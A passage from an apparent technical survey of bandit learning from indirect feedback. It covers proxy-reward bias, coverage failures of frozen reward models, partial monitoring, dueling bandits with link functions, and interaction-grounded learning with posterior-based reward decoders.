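| 10,000 | 743 | 257 | 0.026 |
| 100,000 | 2,350 | 7,650 | 0.076 |
| 1,000,000 | 7,430 | 92,600 | 0.093 |
| 10,000,000 | 23,500 | 976,000 | 0.098 |

The bounds assume that each label equals the true mean reward plus zero-mean noise, which is false when the labels come from a biased proxy. A designer who knows that the bias never exceeds $\beta$ in absolute value can still bound true regret over $T$ rounds by proxy regret plus $2\beta T$. But the added term grows linearly with $T$, and with $\beta=0.2$ it allows a loss of 0.4 per round.

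Recommendation systems face this problem when they use clicks or reading time as a reward. Maghakian and colleagues cite a study of online news in which users clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time, and another showing that time spent on a page depends on its topic, readability and length. A system that maximises reading time may therefore recommend a longer article over a better one. Other biases are less harmful. In a third study they cite, older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones. If a user's age multiplies the click rate of every article by the same factor, it does not change which article gets the most clicks from that user.

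### Corrections that need the missing reward

Importance weighting reweights the recorded labels but does not correct them. Suppose the assistant sent the two replies equally often, and we want to estimate the value of always sending the complete one. The weighted average would be 0.6 with true rewards, but with proxies it is $\tfrac12\times2\times0.4=0.4$. The method correctly estimates the policy's mean proxy reward, but not its mean true reward.

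Doubly robust estimation combines importance weighting with a reward predictor. It starts from the prediction for the policy's action, then uses the recorded reward to correct it:

$$\hat f(x,\pi(x))+\frac{\mathbb 1\{a=\pi(x)\}}{p(a\mid x)}\big(r-\hat f(x,a)\big)$$

The indicator $\mathbb 1\{a=\pi(x)\}$ is 1 if the learner played the action that policy $\pi$ would have chosen, and 0 otherwise. When the learner knows its own action probabilities, the estimate is right on average for any predictor. If the prediction for the complete reply is 0.4, the correction averages 0.2 and brings the average estimate to 0.6.

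When the proxy replaces $r$, the average correction is the mean proxy minus the prediction, so adding it to the prediction always gives the mean proxy. If the mean proxy is 0.4 and the true mean reward is 0.6, a prediction of 0.4 gets no correction, and a perfect prediction of 0.6 drops to 0.4. The correction should use the true reward, but the records contain only the proxy.

Tests for misspecification have the same weakness. Safe-FALCON, from Krishnamurthy and colleagues, checks for a drop in reward. When the assistant switches from choosing at random to always sending the partial reply, the mean true reward falls from 0.55 to 0.5, but the mean proxy rises from 0.45 to 0.5, so a test that uses proxies would show an improvement.

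Collecting 500 genuine ratings of each reply from randomly chosen users would solve the problem, because the observed difference would typically be about three standard errors above zero. Remarks can't solve it, however many we collect, unless we know more about what they mean.

### Biased labels and a class that is too small

A biased label and a class $F$ that is too small can both make the learner's predictions permanently wrong, but only the second problem can be detected from observed rewards. For example, the straight line predicts 0.6 for the long technical reply, which satisfies 80% of half-experts. If the assistant sees true rewards, the designer can compare the average reward among half-experts with this prediction. With 1,000 half-experts, the standard error of that average is about 0.013, far smaller than the gap of 0.2, so the designer can detect the error and add curves to $F$.

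This comparison works because noise averages out within a group of similar users, so it requires enough similar contexts.

Biased labels leave no such trace. Suppose that in one world users ask a follow-up question exactly when they are satisfied, and that the complete reply satisfies 40% of them and the partial reply 50%. In another world, the complete reply satisfies 60% and the partial reply 50%, and users ask follow-up questions at the rates given earlier. The remarks have the same probabilities in both worlds, so no test on them can show whether the proxy is biased. But the partial reply is better by 0.1 in the first world, and the complete reply is better by 0.1 in the second. Every algorithm therefore has regret of at least $0.05T$ in one of them.

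A larger $F$ does not help, because the oracle would fit the proxy more closely. Even if $F$ already contains $f^*$, the learner can still choose the wrong reply. Foster and Rakhlin's misspecification theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the class has limited error and that the oracle receives true losses.

### Low training error and high regret

A learner that trains a reward model once and then changes its behaviour can have high regret even if the labels are unbiased. Suppose an old log contains genuine ratings, with the first of the four replies in 99% of rounds and the second in 1%. The first reply satisfies users with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.3, but the reward model predicts 0.8 and 0.9. Its mean absolute error on the log is $0.01\times0.6=0.006$, and it would be about the same on held-out rounds from that log. If the policy chooses between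 these two replies by maximising the model's prediction, it always sends the second and loses an average of 0.5 a round compared with sending the first.

The log has poor coverage of the action that the new policy prefers. If $p$ is the rule that collected the data and $\pi$ is the new policy, then

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[(\hat f-f^*)^2\big]\le\max_{x,a}\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{p(a\mid x)}\;\mathbb E_{p}\big[(\hat f-f^*)^2\big]$$

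The mean squared error on the log is 0.0036. The ratio is $1/0.01=100$, so the limit for the new policy is $100 \times 0.0036 = 0.36$, which equals the squared error for the second reply.

SquareCB avoids this failure when it observes rewards, because its oracle's guarantee covers the actions the learner chooses, even as those choices change. For a thousand candidates, the guarantee allows a total squared error of 13.8, which the model's mistake would take about 3,800 rounds to reach on the log. If the assistant always sent the second reply, the mistake would reach that limit in only 38 rounds, so the oracle would have to correct its prediction by then. A frozen reward model lacks this guarantee, since its error limit applies only to the actions in the log. If the assistant now receives only remarks, sending the second reply gives it no new rewards to correct the model.

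Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version for reinforcement learning in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. In the bandit case, suppose some policy has regret of at least $L$ per round, and the context-action pairs it uses make up less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the training distribution (here $\varepsilon$ is not the misspecification level). Then there is a reward model with mean absolute error of at most $\varepsilon$ on that distribution for which this policy is optimal.

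We can construct the model by predicting 1 on the pairs that the bad policy uses and the true mean reward on all others. The error on the bad policy's pairs is at most 1, and they make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the data, so the mean error is below $\varepsilon$. The bad policy has a predicted reward of 1 in every context, which no policy can exceed. In the example, the model would predict 1 for the second reply and have a mean error of 0.007.

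The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that a particular training method will find it. Fluri and colleagues also prove that if the training distribution includes every pair, a sufficiently small error guarantees low regret. How small the error must be depends on the rarest pair. With a single context, regret is at most the mean absolute error divided by the smallest share of any action. For the two replies in the log, an error of 0.006 guarantees only that regret is at most 0.6 a round. To guarantee regret of at most 0.05, the error would have to be at most 0.0005.

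Collecting more balanced data helps, but less when there are many actions. If 200 replies are all bad, at least one of them makes up no more than 0.5% of any training distribution, so a mean error of 1% can never rule out a bad choice. Fluri and colleagues show that similar failures can still occur when the designer penalises a new policy for departing from a reference policy.

Coverage matters in interaction-grounded learning too. In the 2021 theorem of Xie and colleagues for a fixed dataset, one part of the sampling error is inversely proportional to the smallest probability with which the learner tried any action. Zhang and colleagues collect their first data by choosing uniformly at random among the $K$ actions, which makes that probability $1/K$. The average error under any other policy is then at most $K$ times the average error under uniform choice, or four times with four replies.

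## What must be known about the feedback before it can reveal the reward?

An assistant that sees only users' remarks cannot learn unless its designer supplies some knowledge of how those remarks arise. Theorists have studied settings that supply very different amounts of this knowledge. In partial monitoring, the learner has a complete table of the signal that each action produces in each situation. In dueling bandits, it knows the function that converts the difference in reward between two actions into the probability that a user prefers one to the other. In interaction-grounded learning, it has neither the table nor the function and relies on assumptions about what the feedback does not depend on.

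### Partial monitoring: a known table of signals

A finite partial monitoring game has a fixed list of actions and a fixed list of outcomes. In each round, the learner picks an action and the environment picks an outcome, which together determine a reward and a signal. The learner sees only the signal, but it knows from the start which reward and signal each combination of action and outcome produces. An ordinary bandit is the special case in which the signal is the reward.

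*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) illustrates the setting with a simple spam filter, which we restate here with rewards instead of losses.

| Action | Reward if the message is spam | Reward if it is not | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "spam" | 1 | 0 | None |
| Say "not spam" | 0 | 1 | None |
| Say "don't know" | 1 − c | 1 − c | The true label |

The penalty $c$ for asking determines how fast regret must grow. Suppose first that $c=0.6$ and that each message is spam with probability $0.5+\delta$ or $0.5-\delta$. The better guess earns slightly more than 0.5 a round and "don't know" earns 0.4, so each label adds at least 0.1 to the regret. Telling the two cases apart takes on the order of $1/\delta^2$ labels. A learner that doesn't collect them risks making the wrong guess, which adds $2\delta$ a round, or order $\delta T$ in total. Both sources of regret are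 of order $T^{2/3}$ when $\delta=T^{-1/3}$. For a million rounds, that means $\delta=0.01$ and about 10,000 labels.

Now let $c=0.4$. If about half the messages are spam, "don't know" is the best action, so getting labels adds no regret. The difficult case is a spam probability of $0.4\pm\delta$, where "don't know" and "not spam" have almost the same expected reward. The learner still needs order $1/\delta^2$ labels, but each adds at most $\delta$ to the regret, for a total of order $1/\delta$. Always choosing the worse action would give regret $\delta T$. The two are of the same order when $\delta=T^{-1/2}$, which gives regret of order $\sqrt T$.

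The general theory asks whether signals reveal the difference in reward between two actions $a$ and $b$. Write $R(a,j)$ for the reward and $\Phi(a,j)$ for the signal of action $a$ under outcome $j$. The learner needs a function $v$ of actions and signals such that

$$R(a,j)-R(b,j)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} v\big(k,\Phi(k,j)\big)\quad\text{for every outcome } j$$

With such a function, $v(a_t,y_t)/p_t(a_t)$ estimates the reward difference correctly on average, provided the learner plays every action with positive probability. For the two guesses in the spam filter, $v$ is 1 when "don't know" reveals spam, −1 when it reveals a legitimate message, and 0 otherwise.

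A game is globally observable if such a function exists for every pair of actions that could each be the best. Local observability also limits which actions the learner may use for the estimate. Two actions are neighbours if the sets of outcome distributions under which each is best share a border. A game is locally observable if the learner can compare any two neighbours using only those two actions and any others that tie with them along the whole border. The learner then never has to play a clearly bad action to find out which of two nearly equal actions is better.

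| Class | Condition | Best possible worst-case regret | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is always best | 0 | $c=0$ |
| Easy | Locally observable | $\sqrt T$ | $0<c\le0.5$ |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | $T^{2/3}$ | $c>0.5$ |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | $T$ | No "don't know" option |

*Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) proved this classification for random outcomes and for most games in which an adversary chooses the outcomes. Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the adversarial case. The $\sqrt T$ entry omits a logarithm in the upper bound, which *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) later removed. No finite game has a rate between those in the classification, such as $T^{0.6}$.

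Dynamic pricing is a more practical example of a hard game. A seller names a price and learns only whether the buyer accepts, not the most the buyer would have paid. The seller can compare two adjacent prices by trying only those two, but must also try the price in between to compare the lowest with the third-lowest, even if that middle price is a poor choice. Bartók and colleagues show that the game is therefore globally but not locally observable.

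These rates describe the worst case. If 90% of messages are spam, a few dozen labels settle the matter even at $c=0.6$.

Knowing the tables does not always help. The two swapped worlds from the previous section become a partial monitoring game if the meaning of a remark is part of the hidden outcome. Under the first outcome, only the long reply satisfies the user, and A means the user is satisfied. Under the second, only the short reply satisfies the user, and A means the user is dissatisfied. The long reply produces an A and the short reply a B under both outcomes, but the reward difference is 1 under the first and −1 under the second. No function $v$ of the feedback can equal both, so the game is hopeless.

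### Partial monitoring with contexts and features

In the spam filter above, every message looks the same to the learner. In *Partial monitoring with side information*, Bartók and Szepesvári (2012) let the learner see a context first, such as the text of the message. The tables stay fixed, but the outcome probabilities now depend on the context through an unknown function from a known class. They measure regret against a policy that knows this function.

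Their algorithm, CBP-SIDE, does not try to estimate the probabilities of hidden outcomes. For each action, it estimates the probabilities of the signals in the current context, with a confidence width. It converts these into estimated reward differences, discards actions that are confidently worse, and plays the remaining action whose signals are most uncertain, after weighting for how much they matter to the comparison. For locally observable games, an adversary may even choose the contexts. If outcome probabilities are linear in a context of dimension $d$, the expected regret with $K$ actions is at most of order

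$$K^{3/2}d^2\sqrt T\log T$$

A similar bound holds when signal probabilities follow a multinomial logistic model. Its rate in $T$ is nearly the best possible, but its other factors are large. With three actions, $d=10$, and the unspecified constant set to 1, the bound exceeds $T$ until about 90 million rounds.

*Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2020) replaces the tables with linear functions. Each action $a$ has a known feature vector $\phi_a$ and a mean reward $\langle\phi_a,\theta\rangle$, where $\theta$ is unknown. After choosing $a$, the learner observes $M_a\theta$ plus noise, where $M_a$ is a known matrix. It can estimate the reward difference between actions $a$ and $b$ if $\phi_a-\phi_b$ is a linear combination of the rows of the matrices $M_k$, where $k$ ranges over all actions. If users care about accuracy and tone but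 comment only on accuracy, for example, the assistant can never learn which of two equally accurate replies has the better tone.

For finitely many actions, the four classes and their rates carry over, up to logarithmic factors. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) reports the same classes for linear games with a nonrandom environment.

Familiar exploration rules can fail in these games. A learner that always plays an action that might be the best will never say "don't know" at $c=0.6$, because no spam probability makes it the best action. It therefore never sees a label. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023), in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making*, note that both optimism and Thompson sampling have this weakness. Their alternative is information-directed sampling, which picks action probabilities that minimise

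$$\frac{(\text{estimated expected regret})^2}{\text{expected information gain}}$$

If the learner only guesses, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, so under this rule the learner always requests some labels. It requests fewer as the possible regret of its best guess falls. The rule achieves $T^{2/3}$ regret in hard games and $\sqrt T$ in easy ones, up to logarithmic factors, and the learner doesn't need to know in advance which kind of game it is playing.

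Contexts can make a linear game easier. An assistant learns nothing from users who never write back, but if $\theta$ is the same for everyone, it can learn from those who do. The 2020 paper shows that regret of order $T^{2/3}$ is possible if every reward difference that matters in one context can be estimated in some other context that occurs often enough. Its algorithm requires the frequency of each context as an input.

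### Preferences with a known link

In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two actions and sees which one the user prefers. The assistant might show two replies side by side and record the user's choice. Both replies count towards regret, so a bad reply adds to it even when shown next to a good one.

If the probability of each choice is linear in the reward difference, learning from comparisons is a linear partial monitoring game. Kirschner and colleagues show that the game is easy when the learner can compare any two actions. It is hard when the learner can compare only adjacent actions in some fixed order, because comparing two good actions may require comparisons with a bad one between them.

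A linear relationship cannot hold for large differences, since probabilities stop at 0 and 1. Most work therefore uses a curved link function $\sigma$:

$$\Pr(a\succ b\mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,a)-r^*(x,b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r^*$ is a reward on an open-ended scale instead of a probability of satisfaction, and $a\succ b$ means that the user prefers $a$. The formula shown is the logistic link, or Bradley–Terry–Luce model. The Thurstone–Mosteller model uses the cumulative normal curve instead. Both links exclude swapped worlds because, under both, users choose the better reply more than half the time. Preferences reveal only differences in reward, which is enough because regret depends only on those differences.

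The learner recovers a difference $\Delta$ from a choice probability $p$ by inverting the link, which gives $\Delta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The slope of this inverse is $1/(p(1-p))$, which grows quickly as $p$ approaches 1.

| Reward difference | Chance that the user picks the better reply | Slope of the inverse link | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 4.0 | 400 |
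| 1 | 0.731 | 5.1 | 510 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 9.5 | 950 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 150 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,000 | 2,200,000 |

The inverse is Lipschitz only if the differences are bounded, and its Lipschitz constant is its slope at the largest difference. If differences never exceed 2, an error of 0.001 in the probability shifts the recovered difference by at most about 0.01. At a difference of 5, the same error shifts it by about 0.15, and a probability estimate that is 0.01 too high would exceed 1 and so would not correspond to any difference.

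### Regret from preferences

A learner can avoid inverting the link by predicting preferences directly. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, define a preference score $2\Pr(a\succ b\mid x)-1$, which runs from −1 to 1. Their regret for a round is the average score that the strongest competing choice would achieve against the two actions played. Given a regression oracle for these scores, their algorithm has regret of order

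$$\sqrt{K\,T\,\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}}$$

once $T$ exceeds $4K\,\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}$. This is the same order as SquareCB's bound with observed rewards, even though the oracle has to predict scores for pairs of actions. With four replies, a million rounds and $\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}=13.8$, the expression is about 7,400.

The result assumes no link and no underlying reward, so users may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But the result requires realizability, meaning the class contains the true preference scores. Saha and Krishnamurthy say sublinear regret by their measure is impossible without this assumption. For a weaker benchmark, they give evidence that existing techniques are not enough for an efficient $\sqrt T$ algorithm.

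If the logistic link does hold, their bound also limits regret measured in rewards. On positive differences, the score $2\sigma(\Delta)-1$ is a concave function of $\Delta$. When no difference exceeds $D$, it follows that

$$\Delta\le\frac{D}{2\sigma(D)-1}\,\big(2\sigma(\Delta)-1\big)$$

For $D=5$, the factor is 5.1, far below the 150 in the table. The steep slope matters when the learner has to estimate the size of a large difference. To choose well, the learner only has to detect that one reply loses 99.3% of its comparisons. It can then drop that reply without knowing whether the difference is 5 or 6.

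Methods that fit a reward function to preferences often have regret bounds with a factor that depends on the slope of the logistic link. If rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, differences can reach $2B$ and this factor is of order $e^{2B}$, or about 22,000 at $B=5$. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, remove it from the part of the bound that grows as a power of $T$. Their algorithm first picks the action that looks best under the fitted rewards. It then chooses an opponent whose estimated reward is high and whose reward difference from the first action is still uncertain. The exponential factor affects only the number of rounds with large prediction errors, and that number grows logarithmically with $T$. The analysis assumes that the logistic link is correct and that the function class contains the true reward function.

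### When the link is wrong

A wrong link does not change the order of two replies that the learner has compared directly, as long as the link is increasing and gives equal replies a probability of one half. But it can change the order that the learner infers by combining comparisons. Suppose the logistic link is true, reply A is better than reply B by 5, C is better than B by 2.2, and D is better than C by 2.2, so A is better than D by 0.6. The learner has compared only A with B, C with B, and D with C, and the better reply wins with probabilities 0.993, 0.900 and 0.900.

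A designer who assumes the normal curve would convert these probabilities into differences of 2.47, 1.28 and 1.28. D would then seem better than B by 2.57 and better than A by about 0.1. More comparisons of the same three pairs would only make the assistant more confident in this mistake. Comparing A with D directly would correct it, because users would choose A about 65% of the time.

Recent evidence on wrong links comes from bandits with observed rewards. *Single Index Bandits* (2025) tested algorithms on four increasing links: a straight line, an exponential, a fifth power, and a signed square plus a linear term. Two established methods, UCB-GLM and GLM-TSL, had much higher regret when fitted with the wrong link. ESTOR, designed for an unknown link, did about as well as the best method on all four, averaged over 20 runs. Because the learner observed rewards in these experiments, they do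 not show how well ESTOR's approach would work in a dueling bandit, where the learner sees only which option was preferred.

### Unknown feedback and three independence assumptions

Interaction-grounded learning has no signal table or link. Under each of its assumptions, the feedback is independent of certain variables given the reward. The table gives an example of each assumption for the assistant.

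| Source | What feedback may depend on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 2021 | The reward alone | Satisfied users press "solved" 70% of the time, whatever they asked and whichever reply they got |
| Xie and colleagues, 2022 | The reward and the action | Satisfied users write "very thorough" after a long reply and "nice and quick" after a short one, whatever they asked |
| Maghakian and colleagues, 2022 | The reward and the context | A satisfied beginner says thanks and a satisfied specialist asks the next question, whichever reply they got |

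In symbols, the three assumptions are $y\perp(x,a)\mid r$, $y\perp x\mid a,r$ and $y\perp a\mid x,r$, where $\perp$ means "is independent of". The 2021 assumption implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. None of them allows feedback, given the reward, to depend on both the context and the action, so they exclude the earlier example in which every user quotes both the question and the reply.

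Zhang and colleagues adopted the third assumption in their 2024 paper because users react differently to the same quality of service. The assumption fails for the follow-up questions in the previous section, because satisfied users asked them more often after a partial reply than after a complete one. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 paper on longer interactions extends the assumption so that feedback may also depend on the final state of the conversation, but not on how the conversation reached that state.

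The third assumption is useful because, for a given user, a reply can affect the remark only by changing the chance of satisfaction. Let $P_1$ be the distribution of remarks from this user when satisfied and $P_0$ the distribution when dissatisfied. After reply $a$, the distribution is

$$f^*(x,a)\,P_1+\big(1-f^*(x,a)\big)\,P_0$$

All the replies mix the same two distributions in different proportions. If the resulting mixtures differ, the learner can order the replies from one extreme to the other, but it does not know which end is good.

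The 2024 paper also assumes that the context and the remark together determine the reward. This assumption fails if a given user might make the same remark whether satisfied or not, which could easily happen with an ordinary follow-up that just continues the task. The learner isn't given the rule that connects remarks to rewards, only a class of candidate rules that contains it.

### Breaking the symmetry

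To tell the learner which end is good, Zhang and colleagues assume that success is rare for an action picked at random and that the best action stands out. In every context,

$$\sum_{a=1}^{K}f^*(x,a)\le\alpha<\frac K2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_a f^*(x,a)\ge\theta>\frac{\alpha}{K-\alpha}$$

The four replies in the running example have mean rewards of 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 1.3. With $\alpha=1.3$, the sum is below $K/2=2$. The best reply's mean reward must then exceed $1.3/2.7\approx0.48$, and it does, with $\theta=0.8$. In the swapped world, the mean rewards are 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9, which add up to 2.7, so the condition excludes that world.

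The threshold $\alpha/(K-\alpha)$ comes from asking which reply was probably sent, given the remark, when the assistant picks replies uniformly at random. Among the rounds that satisfy the user, the best reply's share is its mean reward divided by the sum of the mean rewards, which is at least $\theta/\alpha$. Among the rounds that fail, no reply's share can exceed $1/(K-\alpha)$. The condition on $\theta$ is equivalent to $\theta/\alpha > 1/(K-\alpha)$. In the example, these two values are 0.615 and 0.370. If 61.5% of the remarks of some kind follow the first reply, those remarks must indicate success, because no kind of failure could be so concentrated on one reply. To turn this comparison into a usable reward decoder, the learner also has to estimate the shares from data.

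The condition holds in some natural problems, such as when exactly $s$ of $K$ labels are correct for each context and $s<K/2$. Here $\alpha=s$ and $\theta=1$, because in the table $\alpha$ is the sum of the rewards and $\theta$ is the largest reward.

| Mean rewards of the four replies | Sum | Best reply | Threshold for the best reply | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.48 | Yes |
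| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.43 | No, because no reply stands out enough |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.9 | – | No, because the sum is above 2 |

The condition in the last row fails for a capable assistant if most of its candidate replies satisfy most users. A designer could restore it by adding four useless replies that never satisfy anyone. The eight replies would then have a sum of 3, which is below 4, and the best would need to exceed only $3/5=0.6$. But the assistant would have to send useless replies to real users while exploring. Adding these replies works because the remarks that follow a reply known to be useless are examples of dissatisfaction, which is the knowledge that was missing.

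When there are only two replies and exactly one is right, the sum is 1, so the condition can never hold, because it requires a sum below 1. This is expected, since swapping success and failure gives another problem of the same kind.

The same $\alpha$ and $\theta$ must also work in every context, so two questions can each satisfy the condition separately but fail it together. Suppose a second question has mean rewards of 0.4, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. These sum to 0.6, so on its own this question satisfies the condition if its best reply has a mean reward above 0.18, and the best reply has 0.4. But when the first question is included, $\alpha$ must be at least 1.3 and $\theta$ at most 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.48.

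The algorithms in the 2024 paper take $\alpha$ and $\theta$ as inputs. The designer cannot confirm these values from remarks, because the swapped world produces the same remarks but violates the condition. The designer needs other evidence, such as knowing that each question has only one right answer.

### Verbal feedback with a verifier

A user can explain what is wrong with an answer as well as reject it. For example, "You gave the population of the city, and I asked about the state" shows the assistant what to change. Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite work by Xu and colleagues (2025) that proves regret guarantees for learning from natural-language feedback. Those guarantees assume a reliable oracle for verifying the feedback, so the learner gets the knowledge it needs from the oracle instead of from a condition on the rewards.

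How reliable a verifier must be depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. Suppose a verifier reads each remark and reports whether the user was satisfied. If it is wrong 10% of the time, regardless of the reply and the true reward, a reply with mean reward $f^*$ gets a positive report with probability $0.1+0.8f^*$. For the four replies, these probabilities are 0.74, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.18. The gaps shrink by a fifth, so the assistant needs more data, but the replies stay in the same order.

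Errors that depend on the reply are more dangerous because they can reverse the ranking, as the follow-up questions did for the complete and partial replies. The ranking would also reverse if the verifier's only mistake were to report a quarter of the partial reply's failures as successes. The partial reply would then get positive reports 62.5% of the time, and the complete reply 60%.

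## How does Lipschitz continuity tie predicted rewards to true rewards?

The assistant never observes a reward, but it records which reply it sent. It can therefore train a model to guess the reply from the user's question and remark, and check each guess against the record. The guesses carry information about satisfaction because, as the previous section showed, the best reply makes up a larger share of successes than any single reply can make up of failures.

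Zhang and colleagues build a Lipschitz continuous reward decoder, which takes the estimated probability of the reply that the assistant sent and returns a proxy reward between 0 and 1. A change in the probability changes the proxy by at most a fixed multiple of that change, so small errors in the learned probabilities cause only small errors in the proxies. Even with exact probabilities, the proxies are too low for some replies, but they are right for the best one, which is enough to bound true regret.

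### The action posterior

Suppose the assistant picks each of its $K$ replies with probability $1/K$. The action posterior $h^*_a(x,y)$ is the probability that it sent reply $a$, given the context $x$ and the remark $y$. By Bayes' rule,

$$h^*_a(x,y)=\frac{\frac1K\Pr(y\mid x,a)}{\sum_{a'}\frac1K\Pr(y\mid x,a')}$$

Take a remark that this user makes only when satisfied. For reply $a$ to lead to it, the reply must first satisfy the user, which has probability $f^*(x,a)$. The satisfied user must then choose this remark over other possible ones. Call the probability of that choice $q(y)$. It is the same for every reply, because a reply can affect the remark only through the reward. So $\Pr(y\mid x,a)=f^*(x,a)\,q(y)$, and $q(y)$ cancels from the fraction. The same steps work for a remark that signals failure, with $1-f^*$ in place of $f^*$:

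$$h^*_a(x,y)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{f^*(x,a)}{\sum_{a'}f^*(x,a')}&\text{after success}\\[3ex]\dfrac{1-f^*(x,a)}{K-\sum_{a'}f^*(x,a')}&\text{after failure}\end{cases}$$

Counting gives the same answer. In 4,000 rounds with the same question, the assistant sends each of the four replies about 1,000 times. The replies satisfy the user about 800, 300, 100 and 100 times, so the first reply accounts for 800 of the 1,300 successes but only 200 of the 2,700 failures.

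| Reply | Mean reward | Posterior after success | Posterior after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.615 | 0.074 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.231 | 0.259 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.077 | 0.333 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.077 | 0.333 |

Because $q(y)$ cancels, every remark that signals success gives the same posterior, however common or rare it is. A remark is informative only if some replies lead to it more often than others. Maghakian and colleagues, who introduced this approach to interaction-grounded learning, stress that an unusual remark is not in itself evidence of success.

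The posterior is the same in the swapped world, so it cannot be used to tell which of the two columns means success. The decoder therefore depends on the previous section's condition on $\alpha$ and $\theta$, which rules out the swapped world.

### Learning the posterior from the assistant's own actions

To estimate $h^*$, the assistant picks replies uniformly at random for a number of rounds and records each context, reply and remark. It then fits a function $\hat h$ that outputs $K$ probabilities. The target in each round is a vector $e_a$ with a 1 for the reply it sent and 0 for the others. Zhang and colleagues build the candidates for $\hat h$ by pairing each reward function in $F$ with each candidate rule for turning remarks into rewards, and inserting each pair into the formula above. Since $F$ contains the true reward function and the set of rules contains the true rule, one of the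 candidates is $h^*$.

Given the context and remark, the average of $e_a$ is exactly $h^*(x,y)$. The noise therefore cancels in the same way as in SquareCB's proof:

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat h-e_a\|^2-\mathbb E\,\|h^*-e_a\|^2=\mathbb E\,\|\hat h-h^*\|^2$$

A function that predicts the assistant's own actions nearly as well as possible must be close to $h^*$ on average. The regression uses these observed actions as its labels, so it does not need the reward.

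The data must come from uniform play. If the assistant used inverse-gap weighting with exact predictions and $\gamma=20$, it would send the first reply 82% of the time. This frequency alone would raise that reply's share of the failures from 7.4% under uniform play to 52%, so a high posterior would no longer imply success.

After fitting $\hat h$, the assistant can still apply it in rounds where it doesn't pick uniformly. $\hat h$ depends only on the context and the remark, and it estimates which replies would probably have led to this remark if the assistant had picked uniformly. Maghakian and colleagues instead keep updating their model while the policy changes. They weight each round by $1/(K\,p(a))$, where $p(a)$ is the probability that the policy chose action $a$, so that the weighted data resemble data from uniform play.

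### The step decoder

The simplest decoder returns 1 if the posterior of the reply the assistant sent is at least $\theta/\alpha$, and 0 otherwise. In the running example, $\alpha=1.3$ and $\theta=0.8$, so the threshold is 0.615. If the assistant knows $h^*$ exactly, this decoder has two useful properties.

The proxy never overstates a reward. After a failure, the posterior of any reply is at most $1/(K-\alpha)$, because the numerator $1-f^*(x,a)$ is at most 1 and the denominator is at least $K-\alpha$. This bound is 0.370 here, well below the threshold, so the proxy is always 0 after a failure.

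The step is also exact for the best reply, whose posterior after a success is always at least $\theta/\alpha$, as the previous section showed.

In symbols, if $r$ is the reward in the round and $a$ the action that the learner played,

$$\mathbb 1\{h^*_a(x,y)\ge\theta/\alpha\}\le r,\qquad\text{with equality if } a=\pi^*(x)$$

The proxy may understate the reward for other replies. If the second reply satisfies the user, its posterior is only 0.231, so the proxy is 0 even though the reward was 1.

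Maghakian and colleagues originally placed the step at twice the probability of picking the reply, which is $2/K$ under uniform play. If more than half of the random picks fail, no reply's posterior after a failure exceeds $2/K$, so this step never overstates a reward either. Zhang and colleagues point out that the earlier analysis covers only deterministic rewards, meaning that a given reply to a given question either always or never succeeds. In that case, if $s$ replies are right and $s<K/2$, each has a posterior of $1/s$ after a success. This is greater than $2/K$, so every success is above the step.

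With random rewards, the threshold $2/K$ can be too high. Suppose four replies have mean rewards 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. After a success, the best reply's posterior is 0.5/1.1 = 0.455. This is below $2/K=0.5$, so the decoder returns 0 after every remark and the assistant learns nothing. The threshold $\theta/\alpha$ adapts to this question. With $\theta=0.5$ and $\alpha=1.1$, it is 0.455, which the best reply reaches.

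### How a small error can erase the proxy reward

Reaching the threshold exactly is risky when the assistant has only an estimate of the posterior. Suppose the fitted function corresponds to mean rewards of 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.102, which are correct except that the fourth is 0.002 too high. The mean rewards then sum to 1.302 instead of 1.3, so the first reply's estimated posterior after a success is 0.6144 instead of 0.6154. This error of 0.001 puts the estimate below the threshold, and the proxy drops from 1 to 0.

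The error affects every success of the first reply, so that reply's mean proxy falls from 0.8 to 0. The other three replies already had a mean proxy of 0, so the assistant can no longer tell the four apart.

More data makes $\hat h$ more accurate, but even an error of 0.0001 in the same direction would have the same effect. A small average posterior error therefore does not guarantee a small average proxy error. Lemma 2 of the 2024 paper, which proves the two properties of the step, holds only for the exact posterior.

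A designer could lower the threshold by assuming less about the problem. With $\alpha=1.5$ and $\theta=0.75$, for instance, the threshold is 0.5, and the first reply is well above it. But the theorem has to cover every problem that meets the condition, including one whose best reply is again exactly at the new threshold.

### The ramp decoder

Zhang and colleagues replace the step with a ramp. Let

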